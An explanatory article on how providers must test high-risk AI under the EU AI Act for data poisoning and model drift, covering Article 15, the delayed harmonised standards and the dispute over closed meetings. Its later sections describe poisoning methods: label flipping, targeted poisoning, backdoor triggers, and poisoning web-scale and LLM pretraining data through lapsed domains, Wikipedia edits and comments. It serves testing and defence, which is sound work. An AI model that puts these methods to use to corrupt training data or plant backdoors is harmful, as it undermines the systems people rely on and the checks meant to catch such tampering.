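# Testing high-risk AI for data poisoning and model drift under the EU AI Act

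## What does the AI Act require of high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, places few or no duties on most systems, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job candidates or scores loan applicants. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its lifecycle, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for any of the three.

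Most of these systems contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. To train a credit-scoring model, for example, developers feed an algorithm the records of past borrowers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's predictions of who repaid fit the records. The developers then test the model on records they held back and count its mistakes. After testing, a bank uses the model on new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* follow the same steps. Developers use training data to fit the parameters, validation data to tune the settings that the algorithm does not learn, and testing data to check the system independently before it reaches the market.

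Such a check predicts later performance only if nobody has tampered with the data and conditions stay much the same. Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data to change its behaviour. For example, a spammer who opens hundreds of mail accounts and marks their own advertisements as "not spam" can train the filter to let them through. Model drift is a decline in a model's performance over time caused by distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use. A model that learned house prices from sales before 2020 will misprice houses once many buyers work from home.

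### Which systems, whose duty, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices and toys. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Annex III lists sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as a product example, and CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of sensitive uses. A system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider must document that assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help with this classification but do not interpret Article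 15.

The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own system is both. The provider is responsible for making sure the system complies with Article 15.

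The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The legislators blamed delays in setting up national authorities and producing technical standards, particularly the harmonised standards, which give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance.

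Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption has an odd result for drift, which can occur without a design change. A private bank could keep using an unaltered credit-scoring system that was put on the market in November 2027 while its accuracy fell year after year, and Article 15 would not apply to the system.

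The Omnibus did not reword Articles 9, 13 and 15, which matter most here. The European Commission's consolidated texts of 27 July 2026, *Article 9* and *Article 13*, are not marked as amended, and the Omnibus's list of changes goes from Article 11 to Article 17, with no entry for Article 15. The Omnibus did change where these articles apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify for which Annex I products Articles 9 to 15 may be replaced by product laws that protect people equally well. The Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

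A new Article 42(3) deems some systems to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and a recital of the Omnibus repeats that it applies only to what the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A declaration that does not cover training data would therefore not show that a system meets the requirements on data poisoning.

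### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 sets the general rule: high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently "in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets "appropriate" using neighbouring articles. Article 8(1) ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9(5) allows some remaining risk if it is "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgement. Because the state of the art changes and Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process, the paper concludes that providers must regularly reassess what level is appropriate.

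Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with "metrology and benchmarking authorities" and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies. A benchmark is a fixed set of data, a metric and a procedure that let people compare different systems. The duty is weak because the Commission need not produce a benchmark itself, and the paragraph does not oblige providers to use one that exists.

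Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare in the instructions for use the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of all predictions that are correct, but Nolte and colleagues read the Act as treating accuracy as a goal that various metrics can measure, and as leaving the choice of metrics to the provider.

The choice of metric also affects robustness, which researchers often measure as the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on disturbed or shifted data. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 borrowers default. A model flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the 950 who repay, so 930 of its 1,000 predictions are right. Then the economy worsens, and the model flags only 25 of the next 50 defaulters, with everything else unchanged. Its accuracy drops only from 93% to 91.5%, which makes it look robust,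 but the share of defaulters it catches drops from 80% to 50%. Both figures are correct, so a provider who is free to choose the metric could choose the more flattering one. Nolte and colleagues point to the same problem in research on fairness, where it is called "fairness hacking".

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be robust, meaning "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include backup systems. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data the system later learns from. A model that has stopped learning can also lose accuracy by changing the environment it operates in. Nolte and colleagues argue that its provider may still have to address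 this under paragraph 1.

Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must have measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks specific to AI. The paragraph lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a pre-trained component that someone later builds into a system), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err), attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". A provider that only filters its training data therefore meets only part of this requirement.

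Nolte and colleagues suggest testing whether a weakness is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced with handwritten rules. If the weakness would disappear, it is specific to AI. Data poisoning clearly meets this test, since handwritten rules have no training data to poison.

### The duty to test against a threshold

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, and at earlier stages as appropriate. Under Article 9(8), they must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. This is the legal basis for a pass mark, the value a system must reach in a test before its provider may release it. Because the thresholds must be defined in advance, a provider cannot run the test first and then set the pass mark just below the result.

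The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold." The term is most naturally read as limiting how often a system may fail, rather than forbidding failure, and perhaps also as setting how sure the provider must be of that rate. On this reading, sample size is part of the requirement. If a credit-scoring model catches 92 of 100 defaulters in a test, its true catch rate could plausibly lie between about 85% and 96%, at 95% confidence, so the test cannot establish a rate above 90%. If it catches 920 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 90.2% to 93.5%, which is just enough to establish a rate above 90%.

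Article 9 lets the provider choose the metric and threshold for testing, which must take place before release. Once the system is running, the Act relies on monitoring, whose findings feed back into the provider's risk management.

Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers about the test results, and it goes further than the declaration of accuracy in Article 15(3). The instructions for use must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and which the deployer can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, the system's expected lifetime, and the maintenance it needs, including how often. For a credit-scoring system, the provider might tell the bank which years of lending the test data cover, that a sharp rise in interest rates is likely to reduce accuracy, and that the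 model needs retraining every year. The bank may still not be able to compare two suppliers fairly, since each may have chosen a different metric and test.

### Accident and attack

Nolte and colleagues read paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 as dividing problems by cause, with robustness covering accidental problems and cybersecurity covering deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly, to include resistance to attack ("adversarial robustness"), so much of the research with "robustness" in the title is about what the Act calls cybersecurity. The Act's forerunners also used the broader meaning. An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines and a 2020 Commission white paper both put resilience to attack under robustness, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act.

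The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 does not fit this division either, because it counts accidents as well as attacks among cyber threats. Yet Article 42(2) of the AI Act accepts certificates under that law as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificates cover them. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict here that could leave providers unsure which definition applies.

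Data poisoning falls under paragraph 5 of Article 15, which names it, and drift falls under paragraph 4, which does not. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only 27 dealt directly with a risk specific to AI; the others prescribed processes or documents. The paper lists 40 such risks, drawn from the raters' labels, including data poisoning but not distribution shift. The count of 27 is uncertain because the raters came from the same institution and agreed least on which requirements concern AI-specific risks. The absence of distribution shift is more certain, but it reflects the Act's wording, because the list includes only labels that could be traced directly to the text. Article 15 almost certainly covers drift anyway, because a recession, for example, is an inconsistency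 in "the environment in which the system operates", and a model that gets worse over time does not perform consistently.

Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents, while paragraph 5 requires it only to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness standard is stricter, and suggest this is because providers can mostly control accidental causes but not attackers. That explanation fits a faulty sensor better than a recession, which no provider controls. Paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, even though vetting the people who supply and label the data is an obvious precaution against poisoning. A provider that finds 2,000 wrong labels in its training data may also be unable to tell whether carelessness or sabotage caused them, and therefore which paragraph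 applies.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity. The Commission therefore has an express mandate to encourage benchmarks for drift but not for poisoning. The paragraph's reference to "any other relevant performance metrics" might cover poisoning, since Article 3 defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose and poisoning reduces that ability. Providers must test for poisoning either way, because Article 9(6) requires testing for compliance with all the high-risk requirements, including Article 15(5). Article 9(8) requires thresholds for that testing, so providers will need one for poisoning even if no benchmark exists to base it on, though the Commission's request to the European standards bodies does include cybersecurity specifications.

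### Words the Act leaves open

Nolte and colleagues find several more gaps that testers would face. The Act regulates whole systems, while most research measures models. A credit-scoring system also has databases, an interface and perhaps a filter that catches absurd inputs, and any of these can fail or compensate for a failure elsewhere. They read the Act as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results, but they give no formula for doing so, and the components may depend on one another. The term "model flaws", at the end of the list of attacks, has no settled meaning in machine learning. They propose reading it as flaws that let an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

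The Act also does not define "lifecycle". It uses "lifetime" elsewhere, and the two words may be synonyms, or "lifecycle" may include design and development as well as the years of operation. On the wider reading, a provider would have to consider Article 15 while still choosing its training data, which is when poisoning happens.

The hardest word is "consistently". Some variation is unavoidable, because two training runs on the same data can give slightly different models and every test sample differs a little from the last. Nolte and colleagues report that researchers often measure variability over time by the variance of a metric. If $a_t$ is the accuracy in period $t$ and $\bar a$ the average over $T$ periods, the variance is

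$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t-\bar a)^2,$$

and a low value could count as consistent performance. How low would depend on the context, and they leave that to standards and to the Commission's guidelines.

Variance alone would be a poor test for drift. Suppose one system's accuracy over five quarters is 92, 88, 92, 88 and 90%, and another's is 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88%. Both average 90%, but the variance is 3.2 for the first and 2 for the second, so the system in steady decline appears more consistent. A system that was equally inaccurate every quarter would have a variance of zero. To catch drift, a measure of consistency has to include the direction of change or a minimum acceptable accuracy.

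## Which standards will say how to test, and how far have they come?

The Act leaves metrics, test methods and thresholds largely open because the EU expected harmonised standards to supply them. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. By late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one for the AI Act, on quality management. A draft on cybersecurity, which covers poisoning, went out for comment in May 2026. The standard on robustness, which includes drift, is further behind.

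### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. In February 2026 the European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a standardisation request to one or more of three private organisations: CEN, which covers most industries, CENELEC, which covers electrical technology, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. For high-risk AI it chose CEN and CENELEC. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the drafts in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that the two organisations set up in June 2021.

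CEN and CENELEC then open each draft to a public enquiry through their members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Stakeholders in those countries can comment without joining their national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The members normally hold a formal vote after the enquiry. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request, and cites the standard if it meets both.

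Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards remain voluntary, so a provider may show compliance in another way, but it then has to make its own case that its system's robustness is "appropriate". European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following the standard can in practice be a company's only way to demonstrate compliance.

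A standard can leave more or less for the provider to decide. For credit scoring, it might require the provider to test on loans made after the training data ends, report the share of defaulters the model identifies, and give a confidence interval. It could then set a minimum share, or tell the provider to choose one and justify it. Either version would make "appropriate" testable.

The Commission will judge the AI standards using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible, so that compliance can be verified objectively. Its requirements must concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A clause that only required providers to take suitable steps against poisoning would fail, because two laboratories examining the same system could reach opposite verdicts. In February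 2025, a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the existing drafts. They found problems with the drafts' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together.

Commission officials observe JTC 21 meetings but do not draft the standards. The Commission has no power over technical content that meets the legal requirements, but it can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet those requirements. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

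Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss the deadline in a request and no cited standard covers the matter or is likely to within a reasonable time. Common specifications give providers the same presumption of conformity as a standard, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Guidance would help providers decide what to test but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

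### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it. An amended request in June 2025 extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, as the European Parliament's research service records in its timeline of the Act.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of these measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before passing them to the working groups for final comments. Members would also skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry had a positive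 outcome.

Skipping the vote saves time, but JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a university pointed out during the enquiry that a poisoning test was too easy to pass, the first edition could still include that test. If the Commission cited that edition, providers could rely on it until a second edition replaced it. The Commission could decline to cite the standard, but that would prolong the delay that skipping the vote was meant to end.

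The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission cited it through an implementing decision published on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 sets out how a provider should define, run and maintain the internal system of procedures and responsibilities that Article 17 of the Act requires. Those procedures must include testing, so a provider that follows the standard will have a documented way of organising its poisoning and drift tests, but no presumption that its AI system is robust enough.

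JTC 21 once covered accuracy and robustness in a single draft, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). By July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The data sheet's list of the committee's major drafts had no entry for accuracy or robustness in general. The website of DIN, the German standards body, lists the two subjects as separate parts of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, with accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Both are new projects with a start date of 4 August 2026, though the experts may have carried over text from the old draft.

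| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including poisoning | Public enquiry, from May 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development, July 2026 |
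| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 |

Covering accuracy and robustness in separate documents could make drift easier to miss. If Part 4 let a provider declare only overall accuracy, and Part 5 measured robustness as the fall in that figure, a model could satisfy both parts while drifting in ways that overall accuracy doesn't show. The two parts need to agree on which metric the provider must track.

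EN 18286 gives a rough idea of when the other standards could be cited. In mid-October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were still preparing to open its public enquiry, and the Commission cited it almost exactly a year later. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited around May 2027. The robustness standard would have to enter its enquiry by about December 2026 to be cited before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027, which would leave providers no time to apply it beforehand. This estimate rests on a single case, and a standard about company procedures, like EN 18286, is probably easier to agree on than one about measured performance.

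In October 2026, the Commission also proposed changes to speed up European standardisation in general and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The proposals probably come too late to help the first set of AI standards.

### The cybersecurity draft

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). It is meant to support Article 15(5) of the Act and covers only weaknesses specific to AI. If an attacker steals a password and uses it to alter training records, this standard covers the damage to the model, but other standards cover the theft.

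Clauses 6 to 10 take the provider through circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks and measures in turn. Suppose a credit-scoring model retrains every quarter on repayment records that loan brokers upload. The brokers' access is one of the circumstances the provider has to record. The vulnerability is that nobody checks the uploaded records against bank statements, and the threat is that a dishonest broker invents good repayment histories for a certain type of customer. To assess the risk, the provider combines the probability of this happening with the size of the loss it would cause. It then selects measures in proportion to that risk.

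Clause 10.1 groups the measures against data poisoning under five headings taken from Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The provider in the example might prevent false records by limiting what each broker can upload, and detect them by comparing each batch with earlier ones. It might respond to a suspicious batch by halting retraining and going back to the previous model, then resolve the problem by deleting the false records and training again. The draft defines a "control" measure as one that limits the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running, for example by sending large loans to a human for approval.

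A provider could take all five steps and still have a model that is easy to poison, so the clauses on testing matter more for a pass mark. Clause 11.4 is titled "Poisoning resistance testing" and clause 11.9 "Acceptance criteria". The free sample of the draft stops at the definitions, so anyone who wants to read clause 11 needs the full text from a standards body. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the table of contents of the German edition of 15 May, which shows that clause 11.4 takes up less than a page and clause 11.9 shares its page with several other clauses. That leaves little room for separate pass marks for credit scoring, medical imaging and every other high-risk use.

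According to its scope, the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. These could be numbers, such as a limit on how often a planted trigger may work, or rules for setting them, such as a duty to define the limit before the test and record the reasons. Such rules would fit Article 9(8), which already requires thresholds defined in advance, but they would add little to that article unless they also constrained the provider's choice of limit.

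The third of the introduction's four principles for applying the document loosens it considerably. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is reasonable for a hospital supplier that builds on another company's model, since it may have no access to the original training data and so cannot search that data for tampering. But it also means that two providers could both claim to follow the standard when one has tested its model for poisoning and the other has only explained why it could not. Introductions to standards normally contain no requirements, so the principle's legal weight is uncertain. The principle is also hard to reconcile with the checklist's requirement to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

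Another difficulty is that the draft defines data poisoning more broadly than either the Act or the draft's own scope clause. Article 15(5) of the Act and the scope clause both describe it as manipulation of the training data set. Definition 3.2.12, adapted from a draft international standard, also includes poisoning of data used "during inference or retrieval processes", while the finished model is running. For instance, some recruitment tools look up documents in a company database before they answer a question. If an attacker adds a false reference letter to the database, definition 3.2.12 covers the attack even though the training data are unchanged.

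The wider definition makes some sense, because the false letter can do as much harm as a false training record. But the two attacks need different tests. A tester has to corrupt some records, retrain the model and see how its behaviour changes to test resistance to training-data poisoning, but can test the database by planting documents in it without changing the model. The wider definition also overlaps with the draft's separate entry for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system later processes. If the final standard keeps both definitions, a provider that tests only the training data could say it has followed the scope clause, and an auditor could object that it has ignored the definition.

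### What ISO and ETSI standards offer meanwhile

Providers who do not want to wait can use standards written outside the Commission's request. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple connected units. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of the available methods, grouped into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, and Part 3 covers statistical methods.

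The choice between formal and statistical methods affects what a provider can claim. Suppose the provider of a neural network that decides on loans wants to know whether a 1% change in stated income can turn an approval into a refusal. With a statistical method, the provider makes the change for a sample of 10,000 approved applicants and counts the reversals. If there are none, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.03% for applicants like those in the sample. With a formal method, the provider tries to prove mathematically that no reversal is possible for any applicant within a defined range. A proof supports a stronger claim, but it can be hard to obtain for a large network.

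Neither result would do much to answer the questions about poisoning and drift, because both concern small changes to the inputs of a network that has already been trained. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, could go undetected if the trigger lay outside the range tested. The proof would also remain valid in a recession, even though the network's decisions would be worse because applicants with the same income would be less likely to repay. Many credit-scoring models are not neural networks.

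International standards give a presumption of conformity only if CEN and CENELEC adopt them as European standards and the Commission cites them. The Commission has rejected one candidate, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, as a way of meeting Article 17. It found "foundational differences" between the concepts of risk in the standard and the Act. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, whereas the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

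ETSI EN 304 223, already a European standard, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to end of life. ETSI developed it from a British government code of practice published in January 2025. That code tells operators to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour over time, and names data drift and data poisoning as possible causes. Treating the two together makes sense in a running system, because an operator who notices that a model has become worse will not know at first whether the world has changed or someone has tampered with the data.

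Most of the ETSI requirements concern what developers and operators do, such as documenting where training data came from. They do not set a minimum level of resistance to poisoning for models. ETSI did not receive the AI Act request, so following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. A provider could still cite it as evidence of good practice.

### The dispute over closed meetings

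If the standards do contain pass marks, the experts in JTC 21 will have decided how much failure is acceptable. For a credit-scoring system, that includes how many sound borrowers it may wrongly refuse. When the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, she described such decisions as "broader discretionary choices" that go beyond technical questions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, had complained that the public could not see who sat on the committee, whom its members represented or what they discussed. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings.

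The complaint also alleged that large technology companies dominated the work. Euronews (2025) reported the group's finding that civil society made up only 9% of JTC 21's members. In a letter to the group that same month, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants still came from industry. A year later, citing a 2025 questionnaire, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The membership may have changed, or the categories may differ, since "independent" experts could include consultants with industry clients. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login.

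CEN and CENELEC defended their practice in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their internal rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than is usual for other standards by running a website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The Commission added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise.

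The legal disagreement is about when a standard becomes law. In its 2024 judgment *Public.Resource.Org*, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing those requested in the case. The Commission infers that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect before it is cited. European Ombudsman Anjinho replied in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided the question for documents about the drafting process. She asked for a meeting to discuss the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

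On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman went further and asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She addressed the Commission because her mandate covers EU institutions, not private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. Under the 2024 judgment, the public should be able to read the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 once the Commission cites the finished standard, but without the minutes people may still not be able to learn why the committee chose those criteria.

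## How does data poisoning work, and how much poisoned data does it take?

Training fits a model to its data, so anyone who controls part of the data can change the model. Suppose a bank has records of ten borrowers who repaid, whose debts averaged 20% of their income, and ten who defaulted, whose debts averaged 60%. A simple classifier predicts the outcome whose average is closer to the applicant's debt level, so it approves applicants below 40% and refuses those above. A dishonest broker then adds two invented borrowers with debts of 80% of their income and labels them "repaid". The average for repayers rises to 30%, the dividing line moves to 45%, and an applicant at 43% now gets a loan.

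If the bank had 1,000 borrowers in each group, the two invented records would move the line by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The broker would need 200 invented records to reach 45%, because this classifier averages over all its data, so the effect depends on the share of records that are false. Another simple classifier finds the past borrower most similar to the applicant and predicts the same outcome. One invented borrower who matches the applicant in every detail can be enough to determine that prediction, whether the bank has 20 records or 2 million, unless a genuine borrower matches equally well.

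Anyone who tests a model for poisoning has to assume a poison budget, the amount of training data the attacker controls, and can state it as a number of examples or as a share of the whole dataset.

### What attackers want

Some attackers want the model to make more mistakes overall, perhaps to ruin a competitor's product. A common method is label flipping, which the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines as changing the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. An attacker usually has to flip many labels to do much damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests with 5% to 20% of labels flipped in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At 20%, logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the input features, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the predictions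 of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

Random forests are not always this robust. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong, while gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was more robust. Attackers can do more damage with fewer altered labels if they choose carefully which ones to alter. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attack that reduced accuracy or made training unstable by altering only 5% of labels.

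Other attackers want a wrong answer only in chosen cases, such as their own loan application. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this attack on 30 spreadsheet-style datasets. He gave each model at most 2,400 records and chose cases that it classified correctly. For each case, he then replaced between one and five records with copies of that case that carried the wrong label. A single mislabelled copy reversed the answer in 98.7% of the chosen cases for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and 1.8% for logistic regression. The figures were 53% for TabICL and 65% for TabPFN, two tabular foundation models that read the user's records for each prediction instead of training on them.

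One of the datasets concerns credit. The table gives the share of correct answers that the false records reversed there.

| Model | 1 false record | 3 false records | 5 false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CatBoost | 20% | 85% | 97% |
| TabPFN | 15% | 73% | 100% |
| TabICL | 3% | 90% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Each figure is based on about 40 cases, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the difference between the random forest and logistic regression is very large, and it reverses the MNIST results, where the random forest held up better. The likely reason is the same as in the bank example. Every weight in a logistic regression depends on all the records. With the settings Alparslan used, though, each tree in the forest keeps dividing the records until every group contains only one outcome, so a single record can determine the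 answer for a case just like it. Calling a type of model "robust to poisoning" therefore makes little sense without naming the attacker's aim.

Alparslan points out that stricter settings, which stop a model from fitting individual records so closely, might help. An exact copy is also the easiest poison to find, since a search for duplicates of the applicant's record catches it. A merely similar record would escape that search, but he did not test how well such records work.

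Overall performance is a poor indicator of a targeted attack. In Alparslan's tests of the two tabular foundation models, a standard measure of how well they ranked the remaining cases changed by at most 0.001 on average. Damage to a whole class can also go unnoticed if the class is rare, as defaulters may be in a lender's data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a vehicle classifier that mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars after an attacker flipped 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the training examples, so even complete failure on them could lower accuracy by only about three points, though it is a little odd that accuracy did not fall at all.

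A third kind of attacker plants a backdoor that a trigger in the input activates. Ordinary test data do not contain the trigger, so testing with them will not find the backdoor. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) gives an example from biometrics, where the AI Act treats many systems as high-risk. The software checks whether a camera image shows a live face or a fake, such as a photograph. The backdoor made it accept fakes that carried the trigger, with little loss of accuracy on other inputs.

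### Where poisoned data gets in

The best-studied way to poison training data is through the public web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten popular datasets and described two methods. Some datasets are only lists of links, so an attacker who buys a lapsed web address controls what later users download from it. The main cost is the price of the address. Other datasets include copies of sites such as Wikipedia, and a malicious edit can enter the copy before a moderator removes it. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind, and they supplied a patch that lets a widely used download tool check whether files have changed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of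 Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common collection of training text.

Most text on the web never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often reader comments would, based on simulated comments on stored copies of web pages. Of those pages, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that a comment would reach the final dataset from about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages there would have to target roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many. They tested only one set of filters, and other developers' filters may remove more or less.

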